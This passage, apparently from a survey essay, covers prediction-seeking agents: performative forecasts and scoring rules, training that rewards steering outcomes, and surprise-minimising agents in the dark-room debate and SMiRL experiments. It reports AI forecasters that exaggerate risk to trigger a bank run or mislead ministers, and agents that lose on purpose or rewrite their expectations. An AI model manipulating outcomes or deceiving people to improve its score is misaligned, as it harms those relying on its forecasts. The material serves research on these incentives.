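Martin and colleagues also suggest that the effect might be useful. An agent with only negative rewards would have a reason to destroy itself once it was able to, which might stop it from improving itself into something dangerous. They call the idea tentative and admit that a suicidal agent would pose its own risks. This safeguard would be unreliable for a prediction-seeking agent that is penalized for errors, because the agent might learn to control its inputs first. With a perfect delusion box, it would make no errors, so living and dying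 would both be worth 0 and it would have no reason to destroy itself.

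## If the agent can make the world or itself easier to predict

An agent can also get a high score from genuine observations by making the world more regular. A robot that has to predict what its camera will show could switch off the television and send the children to bed. Unlike an agent behind a delusion box, it would still see an intruder. But it has to work to make its inputs predictable, and its power over the world limits how predictable it can make them.

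Forecasts are one source of that power. When people read a forecast and act on it, they can make it come true.

### Forecasts that make themselves true

*Predictors as Agents*, the forum post mentioned earlier, imagines a system that watches an AI laboratory through a camera and learns to predict what it will see. The staff consult its forecasts, so a good enough model of the laboratory has to include their effects. Two colleagues, Alice and Bob, suspect each other of plotting. If Bob reads that Alice will denounce him, he spreads rumours about her, and she denounces him. If he reads that she will support him, he makes peace, and she supports him. Either forecast would come true, and the post argues that the system would forecast whichever future is simpler to predict.

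Let p be the announced probability of an event, and f(p) the probability that it happens once people have read the announcement. A forecast is consistent if p = f(p). Suppose Bob ignores any forecast of a denunciation below 80%, which leaves the real chance at 50%, while a higher forecast starts the rumours and raises the chance to 95%. The only consistent forecasts are then 0.5 and 0.95, with these expected log scores:

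- At 0.5: 0.5 log₂ 0.5 + 0.5 log₂ 0.5 = −1 bit
- At 0.95: 0.95 log₂ 0.95 + 0.05 log₂ 0.05 ≈ −0.29 bits

An agent that seeks accuracy therefore announces 95% and starts the feud. Its forecast is honest, because the chance is 95% once Bob has read it.

Ring and Orseau's agent would do much the same, although it can't choose its forecasts because a fixed rule makes them. For this agent, telling Bob something is an ordinary action. If it tells him that Alice is about to denounce him, its rule predicts a denunciation and is right 95% of the time, compared with 50% if the agent says nothing. The agent could tell Bob anything that made Alice easier to predict, even if it didn't match the agent's own forecast.

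### When the best forecast is dishonest

Machine-learning researchers call forecasts that influence their own outcomes "performative". Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. The more likely a run looks, the more readers withdraw their money. In their example,

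f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9),

so the consistent forecasts are 10%, 60% and 90%. The table adds the expected log scores, along with two forecasts that are not consistent:

| Announced chance of a run | Chance after the announcement | Expected log score (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9% | −0.44 |
| 10% | 10% | −0.47 |
| 60% | 60% | −0.97 |
| 90% | 90% | −0.47 |
| 97% | 94% | −0.36 |

The honest forecasts that the bank will probably survive and that it will probably fail score the same. The agent scores best by announcing about a 97% chance of failure, which slightly overstates the danger and very probably brings down the bank. The collapse itself doesn't add to the score, but a more alarming forecast makes a run more certain, and up to a point that certainty raises the score more than the exaggeration lowers it.

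Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are worlds with exactly one consistent forecast where some other forecast scores better. They also show that if f is picked at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never consistent, unless it gives some outcome a probability of 0 or 1.

The size of the error depends on the scoring rule. Suppose f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p, so the only consistent forecast is 60%. Under Brier's squared-error rule, the agent does best by announcing 100%, although the real chance is then only 80%. Under the log score, it announces about 82%, and the real chance is about 71%. Oesterheld and colleagues simulated 948 random worlds with five possible outcomes, using a rule equivalent to Brier's. The distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities averaged 0.10. These were toy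 worlds with a linear f, so the average is weak evidence about the size of errors in real forecasts.

### Repairing the score

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for events with two outcomes, a designer who knows how strongly forecasts can influence events can make the errors as small as she likes by choosing the right scoring rule. They also prove that any such rule must penalize the same error far more heavily at some probabilities than at others, and that this imbalance grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the errors arbitrarily small.

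Even if the scoring rule made the agent honest, it would still prefer some honest forecasts to others. If several forecasts are consistent, the best-scoring one is always the lowest or the highest. For the bank, that is 10% or 90%, depending on the rule, and never 60%.

Other researchers have changed the set-up as well as the scoring rule. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, adds audits to the model and constructs a simple class of scoring rules that, unlike strictly proper rules, discourages manipulation. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, ask the forecaster for a separate forecast for each way people might respond.

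Their example shows why a single forecast can be impossible to get right. Policymakers impose social distancing if the forecast chance of many Covid-19 cases is above 50%. Distancing always prevents many cases, and without it many cases always follow. A forecast above 50% therefore prevents the outbreak and any other forecast allows it, so no forecast matches the actual chance. A forecaster who says "many cases without distancing, few with it" is right whatever the policymakers do.

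Even with conditional forecasts, the agent still has an incentive to steer. Suppose ministers choose whichever of two policies has the lower forecast chance of an outbreak, and the true chance is 50% under policy A and 95% under policy B. If the agent reports this honestly, the ministers choose A and the agent expects a score of −1 bit. If it claims that A carries a 99% risk, they choose B and it expects −0.29 bits. Its lie about A is never tested because the ministers don't choose A. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary proper scoring rules generally fail in this setting, and they offer two solutions.

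One approach applies to cases like this, where someone uses the forecasts to make a decision. The forecaster's score combines the decision-maker's utility with a suitably scaled proper score. An agent scored this way would lower its score by steering the ministers towards an outbreak, but it would no longer care only about accuracy.

The other solution scores an estimate of the gap between the forecast p and the true probability f(p). That gap is zero for every consistent forecast, so an agent that knew the true probabilities would have no reason to prefer Bob's feud to a fair coin. The gap is hard to estimate without bias. For squared error, a designer can take two independent outcomes y₁ and y₂ that follow the same forecast, each 0 or 1, and compute (p − y₁)(p − y₂), which averages out to (p − f(p))². A single bank supplies only one outcome, which is too few for this estimate. The rule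 removes the reward for making events less random, but an agent that doesn't know the true probability still loses points for its errors, so it still has a reason to prefer a world it already understands.

### Scoring only forecasts that nobody reads

According to Oesterheld and colleagues, most earlier work on AI oracles, systems that only make predictions or answer questions, tried to remove the influence of forecasts altogether. One approach is to have the oracle predict a counterfactual world that it can't affect. A designer can do this by scoring only forecasts that nobody reads.

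For instance, a random device could seal one forecast in a hundred until after the event. The designer scores only the sealed forecasts, and the oracle doesn't know in advance which ones they will be. Since nobody can react to a sealed forecast before the event, it doesn't change the event's probability, and honesty is again the oracle's best choice under an ordinary strictly proper scoring rule.

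The drawback is that the oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its forecast. In the Covid-19 example, it forecasts many cases, but policymakers read the forecast and impose distancing, so few cases follow. The forecast is still useful as a warning, but nobody can rely on it as a prediction of what will happen.

The method also works only if the oracle doesn't care about later scores. A prediction-seeking agent with a long horizon could use the 99 unscored forecasts to make the scored one easier to get right. In Bob's office, it could start a lasting feud by announcing an imminent denunciation, without lowering its score. Its later sealed forecasts about Alice would then be right far more often. To prevent this, the designer would have to limit the horizon to a single forecast or keep each forecast from affecting the events that later ones are about.

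### Whether training creates the aim

So far the agent has wanted a high score by definition. A system trained only to predict may or may not steer events in the same way. Abram Demski's story about the Predict-O-Matic, an imaginary prediction machine, prompted a debate about this. In the story, an engineer argues that the machine doesn't separate its answer from the observation it expects, so once it takes its own answer as given, the probability of the event "just has to be one".

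John Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, replied that such a machine would not make self-fulfilling prophecies by default. It can't determine what its forecast will be before it has finished working it out. Its model of the world might include a machine called the Predict-O-Matic, but it would need a further reason to treat that machine as itself. One commenter objected that if forecasts can affect events during training, training would favour models that find self-fulfilling forecasts, because those forecasts come true.

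A note later added to *Predictors as Agents* says that its argument is wrong. Suppose two futures, A and B, are both self-fulfilling, and the model gives A a probability of 70% and B 30%. The world then produces A 70% of the time, so the model's forecast already matches its data. Even if B is easier to predict in detail, training does not push B's probability up. It only makes the model better at describing each future. The author still expects simpler futures to get more weight, but because of the model's learning bias, not because the model optimises for them.

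The mathematics makes the disagreement precise. If p changes slightly, the expected log score (here with natural logarithms) changes at a rate with two parts:

(9) Correction: (f(p) − p) / (p(1 − p))

(10) Influence: f′(p) ln(p / (1 − p))

The correction moves the forecast towards the true probability and is zero when the two are equal. The influence term contains f′(p), the rate at which the true probability changes with the forecast. When a higher forecast makes the event more likely, this term pushes the forecast away from 50%.

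In ordinary training, the system makes a forecast, sees one outcome and adjusts the forecast as though that outcome had been fixed all along. On average, this applies only the correction. An agent that maximises its expected score follows both terms. In Oesterheld and colleagues' account, the training method determines which of these a system learns to do:

| Training method | What it favours |
|---|---|
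| Fitting past data that the forecasts couldn't affect | Accuracy on that data |
| Adjusting the forecast after each new outcome, treating the outcome as fixed | Consistent forecasts, chosen by the starting point |
| Trying out forecasts and reinforcing those that score well | The best score, including any gain from influence |
| Selecting between learning methods by their total score over many steps | Methods that exploit influence on later outcomes |

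So Maxwell's side is right about the first two methods, and the original argument in "Predictors as Agents" is right about the last two. Oesterheld and colleagues warn that even training with the right incentives may produce a model that pursues a different objective in new cases.

A system with no incentive to steer can still change the world. *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (2026) describes a common procedure in which designers repeatedly retrain a model on data that its previous version helped bring about. Under certain conditions, this process settles on a fixed point. In the bank example, each new forecast would be the chance of a run that the last forecast produced. Starting from 50%, the forecast falls to about 12% after ten rounds, while starting from 70%, it rises to about 88%. The world becomes more predictable in both cases, but only because readers overreact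 to forecasts on either side of 60%. If readers discounted extreme forecasts instead, the same procedure could end at 50%.

A commenter on Maxwell's post described a more personal version, in which someone keeps asking the machine what he is going to do and often does what it predicts. Although neither of them aims to make him predictable, his behaviour becomes more regular, the machine learns the new pattern, and its next forecasts make him more regular still.

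### Experiments with learners that change their own data

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested which training methods lead a learner to change its own future data. In their simplest experiment, a learner predicts two random numbers at each step. Both average 0, so the most accurate prediction for each is 0. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other becomes exactly 0 on the next step.

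The trick works because the experimenters measure squared error. If both numbers have a variance of 1, honest predictions give an average total error of 2 per step. A learner that always predicts just over 0.5 for the first number has an average error of about 1.25 on that number and none on the second, because it deliberately makes the first prediction worse to make the second easy.

Learners that used ordinary gradient descent, which adjusts predictions a little after each error, almost never did this. Many did once Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, in which many learners run in parallel and copies of the best-performing 20% regularly replace the worst 20%. A learner that happens to predict above 0.5 has easier data by the time of the comparison, so it tends to survive and be copied. The effect was stronger with larger populations and more frequent comparisons. Performance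 was measured the same way with and without population-based training, and no individual learner had to plan ahead.

In a second test, an agent played a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting earned it half a point more immediately but lost it a full point on the next step. The agents' horizon covered only the current step, so they should always have defected. Simple learners did, but population-based training often produced cooperation. Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience, sometimes produced cooperation even without selection between learners. In three of five runs, the Q-learning agent kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time. It usually repeated its last move, so it was often cooperating when it received the reward for earlier cooperation, and it attributed that reward to its current move. Specifying a short horizon therefore doesn't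 guarantee short-sighted behaviour.

Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy they call context swapping, which moves the learners between copies of the environment so that each learner's investment benefits the next learner. This reduced the unwanted behaviour in both tests to nearly the level of simple learners. The main exception was in the second test, where small populations with a comparison at every step still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

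The paper's last experiment, which was closer to a real application, simulated a news service that tried to predict which article each user would click. Showing an article increased the user's interest in its topic, and users who disliked what they saw came back less often. Over 20 trials, population-based training made the predictions accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests further and faster. After a few hundred steps, the audience typically consisted of a single type of user. At equal accuracy, learners trained this way caused more change than ordinary ones only when accuracy was above 60%. Context swapping didn't help.

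This experiment is weaker evidence than the first two, because Krueger and colleagues built the drift into the simulation and the ordinary learners also caused some of it. It does show that selecting for accuracy can increase such drift. In later theoretical work, Oesterheld and colleagues discuss this result and point out that a search that compares learning methods by their accumulated scores will select methods that exploit their influence on the outcome, even when each training step treats the outcome as fixed.

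### When the agent has to predict itself

An agent may also have to predict its own behaviour. For example, a robot sees its own arms through its camera, and its future observations depend on what it decides to do. A simpler agent would be easier to predict, so a prediction-seeking agent might seem to have a reason to simplify itself.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) provides a framework for agents that predict themselves. AIXI considers possible environments and treats its own decisions as coming from outside them. An embedded agent instead considers possible universes, each of which describes the environment and the agent together. It therefore predicts its own actions as well as its observations, and uses each as evidence about the other. The most general version uses a prior that gives simpler universes more weight.

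The framework supports the idea that an agent may have to learn about its own behaviour, but not the conclusion that it would simplify itself, for two reasons. First, Meulemans and colleagues study agents that act for reward, so accurate self-prediction helps them choose well but isn't itself rewarded. Second, a prior that favours simple universes determines what an agent expects, not what it wants. An agent also can't make its past simpler by rewriting itself. The program for its universe still has to produce everything it did before, though the agent may make fewer prediction errors from then on.

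The conclusion follows only if we also assume that the agent scores points for predicting its own actions. Even then, in the definition used so far, the agent chooses an action before it predicts the next observation, so it already knows its current action. It can only be wrong about actions it has not yet chosen.

Suppose the designer also scores the agent's forecasts of its own actions. In the earlier digit example, an agent that kept adjusting its instrument predicted 80 digits in 100 correctly, against 10 if it left the instrument alone. If it also predicts 70 of its own adjustments correctly, its total is 150. An agent that never touches the instrument scores only 110, because it predicts all 100 of its own actions but only 10 digits. If adjusting the instrument raised the number of correct digits only to 30, the total would be 100, and the agent would score higher by making its behavior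 simple and leaving the instrument alone. Its predictor could remain intact, because only its choices have to be simple.

An agent can also be predictable without being simple. It can work out a complicated plan, forecast that it will follow the plan, and then follow it. Each such forecast is self-fulfilling, so the agent can choose the plan that gives it the best score on everything else it predicts. This works if the agent can make its forecast after planning. If its forecasts instead come from a fixed rule based on its past behaviour, it loses one correct forecast each time it does something the rule didn't predict. It would then tend to keep doing what it had always done, and would change only when the change gained it more correct forecasts than it lost.

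The pressure towards habit could be stronger in a world with many similar agents. Meulemans and colleagues' agents treat their own choices as evidence of what similar agents will choose, which is known as evidential decision theory. In the digit example, a habit lets the agent correctly predict 30 more of its own actions per 100 steps. If it also had to predict nine exact copies of itself in the same situation, it could expect to gain another 30 correct predictions for each copy, or 300 in total including its own.

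Evidential reasoning also affects which self-fulfilling forecast an agent chooses. Oesterheld and colleagues note that an agent that considers only what its forecast causes could settle on any consistent forecast if it believed that the forecast had no causal effect on the event. An evidential agent would treat each forecast as evidence about the event and choose the one with the best expected score. If accuracy were its only goal, it would forecast the feud between Alice and Bob even if it believed that its forecast did not cause the feud.

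## What organisms and trained agents do

Some neuroscientists think living creatures behave much like the prediction-seeking agent. According to Karl Friston's free energy principle, organisms perceive, learn and act in ways that keep their surprise low. Yet most animals don't stay in dark corners, where little would surprise them. Researchers have also trained programs to avoid surprising observations. Some learned to play video games, while others learned to hide or lose.

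### The free energy principle

In the technical sense, the surprise of an observation is minus the logarithm of the probability that the creature's model gave it. This is the log score with its sign reversed, so minimising average surprise is the same as maximising the log score. To compute that probability, a creature would have to consider everything that might have caused the observation, which is usually too hard. Free energy is easier to compute and is never lower than the surprise. *The Physics and Metaphysics of Social Powers* gives the formula:

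(11) F = D(q(s) ‖ p(s | o)) − log p(o) ≥ −log p(o)

Here o is the observation, s is its hidden cause and q(s) is what the creature currently believes about that cause. The belief it should hold after the observation is p(s | o). The Kullback–Leibler divergence D measures how far apart the two beliefs are. The inequality holds because D is never negative.

A vole hears a rustle. Beforehand it thought there was an 80% chance of wind and a 20% chance of a fox. Wind causes a rustle a quarter of the time and a fox always does, so the rustle had a probability of 0.4 and a surprise of 1.32 bits. The vole should now think wind and fox equally likely. Its free energy is 1.60 bits if it keeps its old belief and 1.32 bits if it updates. Perception can't lower it further. To be less surprised in future, the vole has to act, for instance by moving somewhere quieter, or its model has to change.

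In *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*, Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012) discuss the free-energy principle through a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher. Friston, the physicist, sums up the principle as "avoid surprises and you will last longer".

### The dark room problem

If creatures only want to avoid surprise, they should find a dark, silent room and stay in it. Sun and Firestone (2020), in *The Dark Room Problem*, raise this objection against predictive processing, the theory that the mind's core aim is to minimise errors in predicting its experiences. Like the delusion box used by Ring and Orseau's agent, the room would make observations easy to predict, but the animal's observations would be genuine.

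Hunger doesn't obviously solve the problem. Sun and Firestone cite the philosopher Colin Klein, who points out that someone lying in the dark could accurately predict that he would get hungrier and then die. A theory that allows only prediction error as a motive has to explain why predictable hunger would make him get up. Klein adds in a later note (2020, in *Predictive Processing*) that the theory has no desires, drives or reward signals to draw on.

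*On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) extends the dark room problem to AI agents that maximise an internal reward. The "dark room" for these agents is whichever state has the highest reward, whether or not it is quiet.

### Two senses of surprise

Friston and colleagues reply that people who raise the dark room problem confuse how much the input varies with how surprising it is to a particular creature. An empty football ground hardly changes, but it would surprise someone who came to watch a match. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* therefore calls the problem a misapprehension about the meaning of "surprise".

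A standard identity connects the two quantities:

(12) average surprise = entropy of the input + mismatch between the model and the input

Entropy measures how much the input varies, and the mismatch is another Kullback–Leibler divergence. The entropy is zero in an unchanging room, but the mismatch can be large, so Friston and colleagues are right that the two senses differ. However, learning reduces the mismatch, so a creature that keeps learning will soon expect the dark, and no other place will then surprise it less. It would leave only if something stopped its model from adapting to the room.

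Clark, the philosopher in the conversation, separates informational surprise from the feeling of surprise. Someone who sees a pink elephant in the room may be astonished, even though "a pink elephant" is the interpretation that best fits her visual input. This distinction explains how someone whose brain minimises informational surprise can still feel startled, but it does not explain why she would leave a dark room.

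### Expectations that come with the creature

Friston and colleagues mainly answer that evolution has given organisms expectations about the life they will lead. Creatures that expect a rich environment find a dark room surprising and leave, while those that expect the dark, such as animals adapted to caves, stay.

Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark call many of these expectations "optimistic predictions" in *Controlled Optimism* (2020). For example, an animal's body may keep predicting adequate blood sugar throughout a famine. As its blood sugar drops, the prediction error grows, and the animal can correct it by finding food. Expectations also differ in precision, which is the confidence the creature places in them. The more precise an expectation is, the more contrary evidence it takes to change it.

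A small calculation shows how much depends on that resistance to evidence. Suppose a creature expects to find itself in the dark 1% of the time and in a meadow the rest, where it sees one of 16 equally likely sights. One version never revises this expectation. Another treats it as 100 past observations, one of them dark, and adds each new observation to the record. Their total surprise over 100 steps, in bits, is:

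| Where it spends 100 steps | Never revises | Learns |
|---|---|---|
| Dark room | 664 | 195 |
| Meadow | 401 | 401 |

The creature that never revises its expectation prefers the meadow. The one that learns is very surprised by the dark room at first, but after six steps it finds the dark less surprising than a typical sight in the meadow. Over 100 steps, its total surprise is much lower if it stays in the room.

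So this reply works for organisms only if some of their expectations are hard to change, and it doesn't apply to Ring and Orseau's agent. According to *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems*, an agent minimizes free energy by making its beliefs fit the world and, if it has built-in preferences, by also obtaining the observations it prefers. The prediction-seeking agent has no preferred observations, and its universal prior gives more weight to simple worlds, so a constant input is one of the easiest things for it to learn to expect.

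### Whether built-in expectations explain too much

Sun and Firestone accept that such expectations would make a creature leave the room, but worry that expectations could be used to explain any behavior. By the same reasoning, we dance because we predict that we won't stay still, and we give to charity because we predict that we will do good deeds. They compare this with B. F. Skinner's claim that people talk to themselves because it is "self-reinforcing". The linguist Noam Chomsky objected that Skinner's claim was either false or so flexible that it ruled nothing out.

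Thornton, the information theorist in the 2012 conversation, had a similar worry. He imagined four camera robots at a football stadium that all minimise surprise but calculate probabilities differently. When a patch of pink appears, one robot crashes into a barrier while trying to sharpen the image, and another does nothing. The third wanders off and finds a tartan flag, and the fourth recognises an elephant and flees. Friston replied that evolution or a designer would select the robot with the lowest average surprise. He accepted that this is a tautology and compared it to natural selection, where survival is both the result of fitness and the evidence for it.

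Van de Cruys and colleagues argue that the theory is testable because, once researchers have specified an organism's body, its environment and its initial expectations, everything else it does must follow from minimising long-term prediction error. They add that ordinary psychological explanations can be just as circular, such as the claim that people do charitable things because they want to be charitable.

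Sun and Firestone's rejoinder, *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, describes a "Homeostatic Room" with a drip and a thermostat that meet every bodily need. Most people would still want to leave. If that is because they also expect to see friends and go on hikes, then calling those expectations "optimistic" depends on what they already want, so the theory still relies on desires, under another name.

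They also point to pessimistic predictions. Someone who predicts that he will drink too much tonight may bring less cash and ask his friends to watch him. If predictions make people act to fulfil them, his prediction should instead make him drink more.

The charge of triviality is strongest when the only evidence for an expectation is the behaviour it is supposed to explain. Physiologists can study how the body regulates blood sugar independently of whether the animal leaves a room, so the reply has content in that case. It has much less content when it explains poetry or charity by an expectation of poetry or charity.

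### Exploring now to predict better later

Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020) argue instead in *Curious Inferences* that a creature minimising prediction error over a long period should accept some surprise now to learn what will help it predict better later. It should therefore be curious and leave the dark room.

The argument works if the creature can't stay in the room forever. Suppose learning about the outside world adds 20 bits of surprise at first, then removes 2 bits from every step spent outside. A creature that must spend more than ten steps outside gains by learning. One that can stay in a perfectly predictable room gains nothing, however far ahead it looks, because its future surprise is already zero. The agent that never pressed its button in front of the dark lamp was in the same position.

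Seth and colleagues, however, have their agents minimise expected free energy, which differs from expected surprise. As Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators*, set it out, it has three parts:

(13) G = −(expected log probability of the observations under the agent's preferences) − (expected information about hidden states) − (expected information about how the world works)

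The agent acts to keep G low, so the last two terms reward it for gaining information. If it has no preferences, the first term is the same everywhere. It would learn nothing in a dark room that it already understands. A strange room that answers two yes-or-no questions about how the world works, each with equally likely answers, lowers G by 2 bits, so the agent goes there. For an agent that minimised only expected surprise, the same 2 bits would count against the strange room.

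Seth and colleagues say these terms arise naturally from the mathematics and balance short-term against long-term free energy. Even if they are right, an agent that minimises G doesn't value accuracy alone, so its curiosity doesn't show that a purely prediction-seeking agent would be curious.

The preferences can also outweigh the reward for information. *Free Energy Projective Simulation (FEPS)* (2024) considers an agent that minimises expected free energy but prefers transitions its model predicts with confidence. Such an agent would stay where it expected the least surprise, which is the dark room problem again. The paper proposes adjusting a scaling parameter so that the agent chooses actions it expects to improve its model.

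Sun and Firestone object that Seth and colleagues never specify whether the long term is a day, a lifetime or the history of a species. They also doubt that prediction explains why people replay a favourite song or why a terminally ill person finally takes the trip she always wanted. Seth and colleagues concede that their approach may not explain poetry and rollercoasters in detail. They describe the free energy principle as a framework for producing testable hypotheses, not a hypothesis itself.

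### If the creature could rewrite its expectations

Neither side in this exchange considers a creature that can edit its built-in expectations at will, so any claim about what it would do is inferred from their arguments and from the earlier results on self-modification.

Sun and Firestone come closest to this question when they ask why a thirsty creature that predicts it will drink should look for water rather than stop predicting that. One answer is that evidence can't change some predictions. But people who fast or go on hunger strike seem to revise their expectations about eating and drinking. Van de Cruys and colleagues say that in a hunger striker, social or ideological expectations temporarily have higher precision than expectations about the body. They also say that a creature's model includes its expectations about when to act and when to revise. So a creature that could edit its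 whole model could edit those expectations too.

In the meadow example, the creature's expectations never change unless it rewrites itself to be completely certain that it will see only darkness. If it scores its future by whatever expectations it has at the time, as a hedonistic agent does, it rewrites itself and stays in the room, because that brings 0 bits of surprise over 100 steps, compared with 401 in the meadow. If it judges by its present expectations, it refuses to rewrite itself, because it foresees that its rewritten self would stay in the dark room and accumulate 664 bits.

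Built-in expectations protect a creature only if it uses the original expectations to judge any change to them. This is the same choice as between a fixed and a current predictor. Evolution would tend to eliminate animals that could easily remove their own hunger, which may help explain why bodily expectations are so hard to change. An artificial agent has no such history, so its designer would have to supply both the expectations and the resistance to changing them.

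### Agents trained to prefer familiar states

Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, trained agents with a reward for unsurprising states. The name stands for "surprise minimizing reinforcement learning". In each episode:

1. The agent acts and reaches a new state.
2. Its reward is the logarithm of the probability of that state, under a distribution fitted to the states it has already seen in the episode.
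3. The program adds the state to the record and refits the distribution.

The agent can also see the distribution's current parameters and the step number, so it can learn to tolerate an unfamiliar state that will soon become familiar.

This reward differs slightly from the prediction-seeking agent's score because the distribution ignores the order of the states. A stream that alternates between heads and tails is perfectly predictable, but a SMiRL agent would lose about one bit of reward per step on it. The agent gets more reward for states that stay the same than for states that change predictably.

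The agent affects the distribution only through the states it visits. Neither SMiRL agents nor the later agents discussed here could alter their own code, so their experiments don't show self-modification. The experiments do provide evidence about whether agents make their inputs trivial or avoid learning about the world.

In some games, the agents learned useful skills without any reward for the task itself. After 3,000 training epochs, the SMiRL agent played a small version of *Tetris* almost perfectly and didn't lose, matching the record of an agent trained directly to avoid losing. In two *Doom* scenarios, it learned to dodge fireballs. Simulated humanoids braced themselves at a cliff edge, and they fell less often there, on a moving treadmill, and on a pedestal where objects hit them. Novelty-seeking agents did badly in comparison. They filled the *Tetris* board with new patterns, and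 some of the humanoids jumped off the cliff.

Berseth and colleagues chose worlds that become disorderly if the agent does nothing useful. To measure this property, they compared the entropy of the states reached by SMiRL and by a novelty-seeking agent with the entropy reached by a random agent, then added the two differences:

| Game | Novelty-seeking minus random | SMiRL minus random | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
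| DefendTheLine (*Doom*) | −0.3 | −43.1 | −43.4 |
| *Tetris* | +1.5 | −11.9 | −10.4 |
| TakeCover (*Doom*) | −1.2 | −7.3 | −8.5 |
| RiverRaid | −5.5 | +5.8 | +0.3 |
| Gravitar | +30.8 | −26.5 | +4.3 |
| Berzerk | +17.2 | −2.9 | +14.3 |

A strongly negative sum means even random play leads to disorder, so the agent needs skill to keep things calm. A positive sum means an agent has to work to make anything new happen. The measure is rough. In *Gravitar*, for example, SMiRL reduced entropy more than it did in *Tetris*, but novelty-seeking increased it even more. Berseth and colleagues expect SMiRL to do poorly in most Atari games, and they warn that in static worlds it may find trivial ways to keep entropy low.

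As with the button and the lamp, whether the agent does anything useful depends on whether doing nothing would leave it surprised.

Berseth and colleagues also gave SMiRL something like built-in expectations. When they began the record with a picture of a *Tetris* board in a box or checkerboard pattern, the agent arranged its pieces to match. A humanoid whose record began with eight examples of walking learned to walk faster and fell less often when it also had a reward for walking. These results support the idea that initial expectations can direct a surprise-minimising agent towards a goal. But the designers chose those expectations, so the results don't explain where an organism's desires come from, which was Sun and Firestone's question.

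In a simulation of energy pricing, *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* added a surprise-minimising (SMiRL) reward, with a weight of about 0.12, to the task reward. Energy use was steadier than with the task reward alone. Steady energy use was one of the aims, so minimising surprise helped with the task.

### Losing on purpose, and hiding

An appendix to the SMiRL paper describes less useful behaviour. In the *Doom* scenarios, agents learned to end the episode as soon as possible, which returned them to a similar starting state, so Berseth and colleagues had to make them invulnerable during training. In *Tetris*, agents quickly stacked pieces into a single tower and lost, so the researchers changed the game so that losing cleared the board without ending the episode.

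The *Tetris* reward is never positive, so the agent had a second reason to lose early, which Martin and colleagues identified for agents with only negative rewards. But early endings can't explain all of SMiRL's success. When Berseth and colleagues fixed the length of the humanoid episodes, the agents still learned to fall less often in the cliff and pedestal tasks.

Another experiment tested whether an agent would accept more surprise now for less later. In HauntedHouse, enemies chase the agent, which can reach a safe room only by finding doors whose positions change every episode. Agents trained with SMiRL alone didn't explore enough to discover the safe room. After Berseth and colleagues added a bonus for visiting new places, the agents learned to search for the doors, even though searching raised their surprise early on. A trained agent has to come across the benefit of searching before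 it can learn the strategy, whereas an ideal planner could have worked it out in advance.

Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Information is Power*, tested a version of the dark room in a simulated world called TwoRoom. It has an empty room and a busy one, where two particles move until the agent stops them by "tagging" them. The agent sees only a small area around itself. An agent rewarded for unsurprising observations often stayed in the empty room and left the particles moving. An agent rewarded for information about hidden states found and watched the particles but didn't stop them.

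Rhinehart and colleagues' own agent, IC2, maintains a belief about the whole world, including what it can't currently see. Its reward favours keeping that belief certain and unchanged over time. A simplified case with one particle that jumps at random among 16 places shows why this makes a difference. All figures are in bits per step:

| What the agent does | Surprise of what it sees | Uncertainty about the particle now | Entropy of its beliefs over the episode |
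|---|---|---|---|
| Hides in the empty room | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Watches the moving particle | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Has stopped the particle | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent can get a perfect score on the first measure by hiding, and on the second by watching the particle. It can get a perfect score on the third only by stopping the particle, and the third is the measure the IC2 agent is trained to lower. In the TwoRoom experiment, the IC2 agent looked for the particles and stopped them.

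This works only if the agent's model includes the particles. Rhinehart and colleagues note that an agent that never encounters moving objects, or can't represent them, could choose not to move. They therefore trained a separate policy to explore places where the model was inaccurate. It also follows that an agent able to edit its model could become certain by deleting the particles from it, though they don't discuss this.

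### Recent attempts to avoid inactivity

*Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proposes an agent that can either minimise or maximise surprise. It learns to choose whichever objective moves the entropy of its states further from what a random agent would produce. In a quiet world it can change entropy more by increasing surprise, and in a chaotic world by reducing it. The dark room is no longer a good choice in a quiet world, but only because the agent has stopped minimising surprise there.

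Furutanpey and Dustdar argue that switching between opposite rewards makes the learning target unstable. They also point out that Friston's answer to the dark room problem relies on built-in expectations, which SMiRL's reward lacks. Their alternative is a single reward:

(14) U = expected information about how the world works − λ × (expected randomness of the next state)

Here λ sets the size of the penalty for randomness. A deterministic place where the agent would learn the answer to one yes-or-no question, with both answers equally likely beforehand, is worth 1. A fully understood dark room is worth 0, and a coin the agent knows to be fair is worth −λ. The agent therefore leaves the dark room when it can learn something elsewhere, and it doesn't spend time on the coin.

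Furutanpey and Dustdar focus on theory and test the agent in two small grid worlds, one with randomly moving butterflies to catch and one with a fixed maze. They first considered using disagreement between several neural networks to estimate how much the agent had left to learn, but the measured disagreement was only about 10⁻⁷. The networks had converged on similar answers, so their agreement did not reliably show that the agent had nothing left to learn. The working version mainly counts how often the agent has tried each action in each situation.

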